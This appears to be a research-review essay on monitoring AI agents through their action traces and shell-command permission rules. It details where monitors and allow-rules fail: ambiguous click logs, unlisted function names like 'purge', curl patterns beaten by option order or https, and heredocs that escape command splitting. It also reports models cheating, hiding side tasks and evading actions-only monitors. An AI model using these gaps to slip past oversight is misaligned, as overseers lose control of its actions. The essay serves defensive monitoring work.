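Until researchers compare interfaces directly, a test on a single interface can still show which records a monitor couldn't use. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) examines the actions in the cases its monitor missed. The agents had a shell, file tools, a web browser and a chat program, so their traces mix several kinds of record.

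### Rules that choose what a language model audits

Checking every action with a language model is expensive, so the monitor works in two stages. First, a set of fixed rules, called the gate, checks each action before the agent carries it out. A rule can match a single action, such as a shell command that contains a certain pattern, or a sequence, such as reading confidential data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a language model called the auditor reviews the action together with the task and the agent's recent records, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the monitor then blocks the action and stops the agent.

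The language model that serves as the auditor also wrote the rules, in a separate role called the optimizer. It started with a single rule that sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out. In each of five rounds, it examined missed harmful runs and false alarms from the training data, then proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system accepted a proposal only if it raised

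J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, C is the average number of tokens the auditor used per run, and C₀ is that number at the start. The first version caught 47.5% of the harmful training runs and flagged 5% of the safe ones, so J was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds the rates were 95% and 7.5%, the cost had fallen to 46% of its starting value, and J was 0.829.

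The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of simulated office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed existing recordings of four older models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. They kept only runs in which a check of the final state of the files and programs agreed with a language model's judgment of the whole run. They also left out runs in which the agent tried something unsafe but didn't finish it, so borderline cases are rarer here than in practice. The test set had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, all on tasks withheld from the optimizer.

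| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Two stages, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Two stages, tuned | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything. It caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66 and flagged four safe runs instead of eight.

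Before tuning, the auditor examined nearly three times as many actions as it did afterward but caught only half as many unsafe runs. Tuning changed both the gate and the auditor's instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The better instructions probably account for much of the gain, since a readable record is of limited use to an auditor that hasn't been told what to look for.

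The false-positive rate is less certain than the table suggests. On a separate validation set, the tuned monitor flagged eight of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), even though most of the validation tasks had also appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. A company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have to investigate about 60 false alarms at the test rate and about 240 at the validation rate.

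The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safeguards rejected some requests because the traces contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted every rejection as a detection, and 14 of the tuned monitor's 59 detections were based only on rejections, not on the auditor's judgment. Without those 14, the monitor's detection rate would be at least 55.6%. In one case, the safeguards rejected a trace because the task asked for screenshots taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word.

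The team also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, one to obtain a secret key and one to destroy a data store. The monitor caught all 20 attack runs and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless ones. But the harmless runs contained hardly any sensitive operations, and the gate sent the auditor only one action from the first set of harmless runs and none from the second. The lack of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can avoid them.

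### The actions that the gate skipped

Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned version missed. In five of them, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. In the other five, the gate never sent the decisive action to the auditor. Two of these actions were browser clicks, and the other three were a Python library call, a software package upgrade, and the agent's final report.

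The clicks were uninformative because the log identified what the agent had clicked only by a number. A simplified entry might read `click(element=147)`. Element 147 could be "Next" on one page and "Delete project" on another, so a rule based only on the entry could not flag the second without also flagging the first. The number is slightly more informative than screen coordinates because it identifies exactly one button, but which button depends on the page that was open at the time. The auditor flagged these clicks when it examined every action, presumably because it also had the earlier records.

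This problem looks easy to fix. The software that performs the click can usually read the button's text, so it could log `click(element=147, text="Delete project")` without changing anything for the agent. If the button is labelled "OK", the monitor would still need to see the surrounding page.

The gate missed the Python call for a different reason. The call's text showed what the agent was doing, but in words that the gate's rules didn't include. For example, a rule that looks for `rm`, `delete` and `drop` would miss a script that calls a library function named `purge`. The rule writer can add `purge`, but Python has many thousands of libraries, and each developer chooses the function names. The gate missed the package upgrade for the same reason. With typed tools, the rule writer can go through a finite list and decide which operations need an audit.

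The final report is harder to monitor with any interface. No rule covered reports, and a rule that did would have to judge their wording. A custom `submit_report` tool wouldn't change this, because the report would still be free text.

Better records might therefore have prevented four of the ten misses: the two clicks, the Python call and the upgrade. They would have helped less in the five runs where the auditor saw the right action but underestimated it. The auditor's verdicts also seem to vary somewhat, since the tuned version caught three unsafe runs that the full audit missed.

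### Learning the usual order of named calls

A monitor can also learn from past runs which tool calls normally follow which. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads only a gateway's record of the tool calls, their inputs and results, and their order. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may not be able to obtain.

One of their test agents works for a clinic. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs two checklists:

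```
Normal run   keywords -> recommend -> orthopaedics -> psychiatry

Units        keywords -> recommend -> orthopaedics
             keywords -> recommend -> psychiatry

Condition    orthopaedics: knee pain, arm pain, ankle pain ...
```

The monitor builds its model of normal behaviour in three steps:

1. **Levels.** The software gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool occurs in any normal run, and adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. Some runs fetch the psychiatry checklist first, so the two departments end up on the same level.
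2. **Units.** It splits each run into short sequences with one tool from each level. The order of the two departments then no longer matters.
3. **Conditions.** A language model states what led to the last call in each unit, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics. It then merges the conditions of all units that contain the same calls.

The monitor splits a new run in the same way. If it finds a sequence of calls that never occurred in training, it flags the run. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the details fit the stored conditions. An agent that fetches a checklist before asking for a recommendation fails the first check, and one that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry fails the second.

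Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on one that handles a car maker's purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The rest contained familiar sequences with the wrong content, as when the agent sent the equipment division a request for a service.

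The paper gives precision, recall and accuracy, and the false-positive rates below follow from those figures:

| Language model in the monitor | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

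The learned structure clearly helped. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 78% of the abnormal clinic traces, with about 5% false positives.

The kind of abnormal trace that was easier to catch depended on the agent. On the purchasing agent, the monitor caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, whichever language model it used, but it missed 20 of 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content when using DeepSeek-V3 and 86 when using Gemma. On the clinic agent, most of the models did slightly better on familiar sequences with the wrong content. DeepSeek-V3, for example, missed two of these and nine unfamiliar sequences.

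The researchers also tried the monitor on a technology company's own agent, which searches code for security flaws. The company's testers altered the order or content of the agent's steps, for example by getting it to write its report before running its checks. The monitor caught 132 of 140 such cases. Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, so a change in the order of their steps is a strong sign that something is wrong. A coding agent may search, edit and test in a different order each time it does the same task, in which case an unfamiliar order is a much weaker sign of a problem.

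### If every call were named `bash`

Liu and colleagues didn't test their method on an agent with only a shell, but their published algorithm makes the likely result fairly clear. One tool name produces only one level, and the software treats calls on the same level as interchangeable, so it would split a run of five commands into five units of one call each. Every unit would be `bash`, which the monitor has seen before, so the check on order could never raise an alarm.

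The check on conditions would also become much less effective. The software merges the conditions of all units that have the same calls, so here it would merge every condition from every task. It then instructs the language model to accept a match if at least one pair of items is similar, so almost any command that resembled an earlier one would pass.

One of the paper's experiments comes close to this situation. Removing the levels and keeping everything else lowered the F1 score on the clinic data from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. In one example, the language model combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule and left the oncology visit out of one of its conditions. Removing the conditions instead lowered the scores less, to 0.908 and 0.892. The traces in this experiment still contained the tools' names, so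 the scores could be lower for a log containing only `bash` calls.

The names can identify resources rather than bespoke operations. The clinic agent's 18 departments all offer the same operation, `GetVisitChecklist`, and differ only in which server provides it, but the monitor treats them as 18 different tools. A general `api_call` tool could supply similar labels if the monitor combined each call's method and path. With a shell, another program would first have to turn each command into a label, and its mistakes would carry over into the detector.

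### Approving shell commands by rule

Coding agents already let users decide in advance which commands the agent may run without asking. Software in the agent then tries to check whether each new command is one of them.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows how much work it takes to check shell commands against rules. Claude Code compares each rule's pattern with the text of a command. It first splits combined commands into parts and removes certain prefixes, so that a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. It also treats some programs specially. For example, a rule that allows `find` doesn't cover a `find` command that deletes files, and Claude Code normally asks the user before running one. Developers have to add a special case for every program that has a dangerous option, much as they have to give a monitor lists of codes for `ioctl`.

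Rules about a command's arguments are still "fragile", in Anthropic's word. The documentation gives the example of a pattern meant to limit `curl` to GitHub:

```
curl http://github.com/ *
```

The pattern doesn't match if the agent puts an option before the address, writes `https`, keeps the address in a variable or follows a redirect from another site. Each mismatch can interrupt the user needlessly if the rule allows commands, and lets a command through if the rule forbids them.

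Claude Code also has a separate tool for fetching web pages, with rules such as `WebFetch(domain:github.com)`. The software compares the host name in the requested address with the rule, so the rest of the address doesn't matter. This makes the rule precise, but it covers only that tool. The documentation points out that an agent that also has a shell can still reach any site with `curl`.

Rules about files have the same gap. A rule against reading a file applies to Claude Code's file tools and to shell commands that the software recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold regardless of the command. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits what programs can access.

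OpenAI's *Rules*, the equivalent page for its coding agent Codex, describes a different limit on splitting scripts. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. It therefore checks `git add . && rm -rf /` as two commands, and permission for the first doesn't extend to the second. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection of output to a file, Codex doesn't interpret it and applies the rules to the whole script as one `bash` call.

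This is a cautious choice, but it affects a kind of command that capable agents often write. GPT-5.5, for example, used heredocs, which are a form of redirection, in most of its shell calls on Mak and colleagues' analysis tasks. Codex would probably treat most of those calls as single blocks, so a rule about `git add` or `rm` would not match those commands inside them.

Named tools allow a simpler safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool whose developer has marked it as destructive. The developer of `delete_customer` can mark it once to cover every call. A mark on `bash` would not distinguish harmless calls from destructive ones, because the same tool can list a folder or erase it. The safeguard depends on the developer, and a tampered tool package could omit the mark.

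*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, found that the program approving a command and the shell running it can parse the same command differently, so even a careful check of the text may not show what the command will do.

### Actions with and without the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it along with the tool calls. Zhang and colleagues' auditor receives whatever reasoning the agent has logged, so their 81.5% doesn't measure how much a monitor can learn from the actions alone. They didn't repeat the test without the reasoning.

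*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison between monitoring actions alone and also reading the agent's reasoning, using recorded runs in which some agents pursued a hidden side task. Reading the reasoning helped when an agent mentioned the side task there but left no sign of it in its tool calls. In the shop, for example, an agent might delete customer 4471 after writing that this entry has Ana's current address and that losing it would hurt the business. None of the six records of the deletion includes that reasoning. The researchers still used only actions in their main tests, because a monitor may not have access to the reasoning and the reasoning may not be truthful.

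*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap in small models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors did far worse when they could read only the models' "actions", but these were written answers, not tool calls. In several examples, the answers became shorter with more passes and no longer mentioned a hint that the model had used, although the reasoning still did. This is weak evidence about agents, because a tool call changes something whether or not the model explains it.

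A model's reasoning can also reveal less than its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models cheat, meaning that they reach a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. AISI reports that every model it has tested for this attempted to cheat, that the models often didn't reason about it in their chain of thought, and that they didn't reliably admit it when asked. When the chain of thought omits the cheating, a monitor has to find it in the model's actions.

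Both kinds of evidence may be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), describes one simulated test in which recent models got past an actions-only monitor much more often than earlier models had. The monitor still caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

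A designer can move part of the agent's explanation from its chain of thought into the tool call by requiring an argument such as `duplicate_of`. The agent could give a false answer in either place, but the tool can reject any call that omits the argument.
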